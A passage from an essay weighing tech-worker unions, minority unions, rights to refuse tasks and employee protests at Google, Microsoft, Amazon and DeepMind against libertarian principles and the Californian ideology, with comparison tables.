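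Under American law, a union with majority support also bargains for the workers who voted against it. In just under half of the states, a contract can also require non-members to pay the union a fee. Libertarians disagree about such contracts. Hayek thought the law should not enforce agreements that made union membership a condition of employment, while Milton Friedman thought that banning them would interfere with freedom of contract.

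Defenders of majority rule point out that employees rarely negotiate their own terms. An engineer who votes against a union gets a health plan she did not choose, but her employer chose her previous one. A libertarian would answer that she accepted the employer's terms when she took the job, whereas the union's terms came from other people's votes. The difference is small for someone employed at will, because her employer could already change most of her terms and leave her to accept them or resign, and she can still resign under a union. But a highly skilled engineer who had negotiated an unusually good deal could be worse off under the union's terms.

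Microsoft's games unions are easier to defend on libertarian grounds because the company chose to stay neutral and recognise them. This is a little like a business choosing to buy all its supplies from one firm. But the law still requires each union to represent its whole bargaining unit, and Microsoft cannot withdraw recognition whenever it likes.

A minority union such as the Alphabet Workers Union comes closer to what Hayek accepted, because it binds only its members. But it relies on the law against dismissing people for organising, which limits an employer's freedom to choose its staff. A strict libertarian would have let Shannon Wait's employer suspend her for complaining about her job. On the same principle, employers would be free to discourage unions by making jobs more attractive. According to Tarnoff, electronics firms in what became Silicon Valley introduced stock options and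 staff cafeterias in the 1930s and 1940s explicitly for that purpose.

Whether a right to refuse tasks is compatible with libertarian principles depends on how staff obtain it. If a researcher and Google agree to put it in her contract, they are exercising their freedom to set their own terms. A law that gave the right to every researcher would be regulation. DeepMind's staff are acting collectively, through their union, to win each of them the right to refuse tasks that violate their conscience.

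| Arrangement | Whom it binds without their consent | Likely libertarian view |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter or joint resignation | Nobody | Acceptable |
| Minority union | Nobody, though the law restricts dismissals | Acceptable without the legal protection |
| Union that the employer willingly recognises | Non-members in the unit | Disputed |
| Union that wins a contested US election | Non-members and the employer | Objectionable |
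| Right to refuse tasks, by individual contract | Nobody | Acceptable |
| Right to refuse tasks, by law | Employers | Objectionable |
| Worker-owned company | Nobody, unless taxpayers subsidise it | Acceptable without the subsidy |

Silicon Valley's founders have not usually drawn these distinctions. They dislike unions in general, and Barbrook and Cameron described a loose set of attitudes without a strict theory of consent behind it. A minority union can therefore be consistent with libertarian philosophy and still conflict with Silicon Valley's culture.

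### What the demands contradict

Staff can ask for better treatment or for a say over the product, and these demands conflict with different parts of the Californian ideology. A union could double its members' pay without questioning what they build, and the signatories of the Maven letter did not ask for money.

| Demand | Individual contracts serve workers better | Technology and markets work better than politics | Owners should decide what is built |
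|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract on pay and dismissal | Contradicts | Compatible | Mostly compatible |
| End to forced arbitration | Partly contradicts | Compatible | Compatible |
| End to military contracts | Compatible | Depends on the reason | Contradicts |
| End to cloud contracts with oil companies | Compatible | Partly contradicts | Contradicts |
| Employee on the board | Compatible | Compatible | Partly contradicts |
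| Right to refuse tasks | Depends on how staff obtain it | Compatible | Partly contradicts |
| State regulation of AI laboratories | Compatible | Contradicts | Contradicts |

Union contracts conflict most clearly with the claim that individual contracts and job mobility serve workers better. Workers at Blizzard wanted rules on severance and dismissal that no single employee could have obtained. Google's employees had each signed a contract with an arbitration clause, and they got the clause removed only by acting together, though they did not ask for collective bargaining.

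Protests about products conflict with this claim much less than they seem to. Tarnoff explains that the Maven campaign worked partly because Google feared low morale would drive its engineers away. The engineers acted collectively, but their strength came from the job mobility that adherents of the Californian ideology recommend.

Employees' views on technology and markets are harder to determine, because people who distrust their executives do not necessarily distrust markets. One test is whether a protest would end if the company got a chief executive who shared the staff's values. In 2023, OpenAI's staff wanted a particular chief executive back and did not object to the market. Google employees who felt that their managers had betrayed the slogan "Don't be evil" may only have wanted better managers.

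Other staff blame the economic system, including Meredith Whittaker, a leading organiser at Google. She told an interviewer that the pursuit of profit and shareholder value shapes what tech companies build and whom their products harm. On that view, a kinder chief executive would face the same pressure from investors. Tarnoff finds weaker forms of this criticism across the movement, such as a call by Microsoft workers to put "children and families above profits", but he says that by no means everyone shares Whittaker's analysis.

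Demands for regulation contradict the claim about markets more directly, because the workers making them want the state to set limits that competition will not. The Amazon climate walkout is a mixed case, because its organisers wanted the company to turn away profitable customers but addressed their demands to Amazon, not to a government. Many protesters also keep a strong faith in technology. Travaglini describes them as worried about doing harm because they believe their work can change the world.

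Organised staff most directly oppose the claim that founders and owners should decide what is built. The New Republic reports that Amazon employees petitioned their chief executive to let them choose what they worked on and have "a say in how it is used". Most such demands, however, are vetoes. The campaigns against military and immigration contracts shared the slogan "Tech won't build it" and seldom proposed what the company should build instead. If a veto succeeds, the owners still choose among the remaining options.

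An employee on the board would take part in all major decisions but could lose every vote. In a worker-owned company, the staff could choose the products, and a believer in the Californian ideology would have no obvious reason to object, because the owners would still decide what to build.
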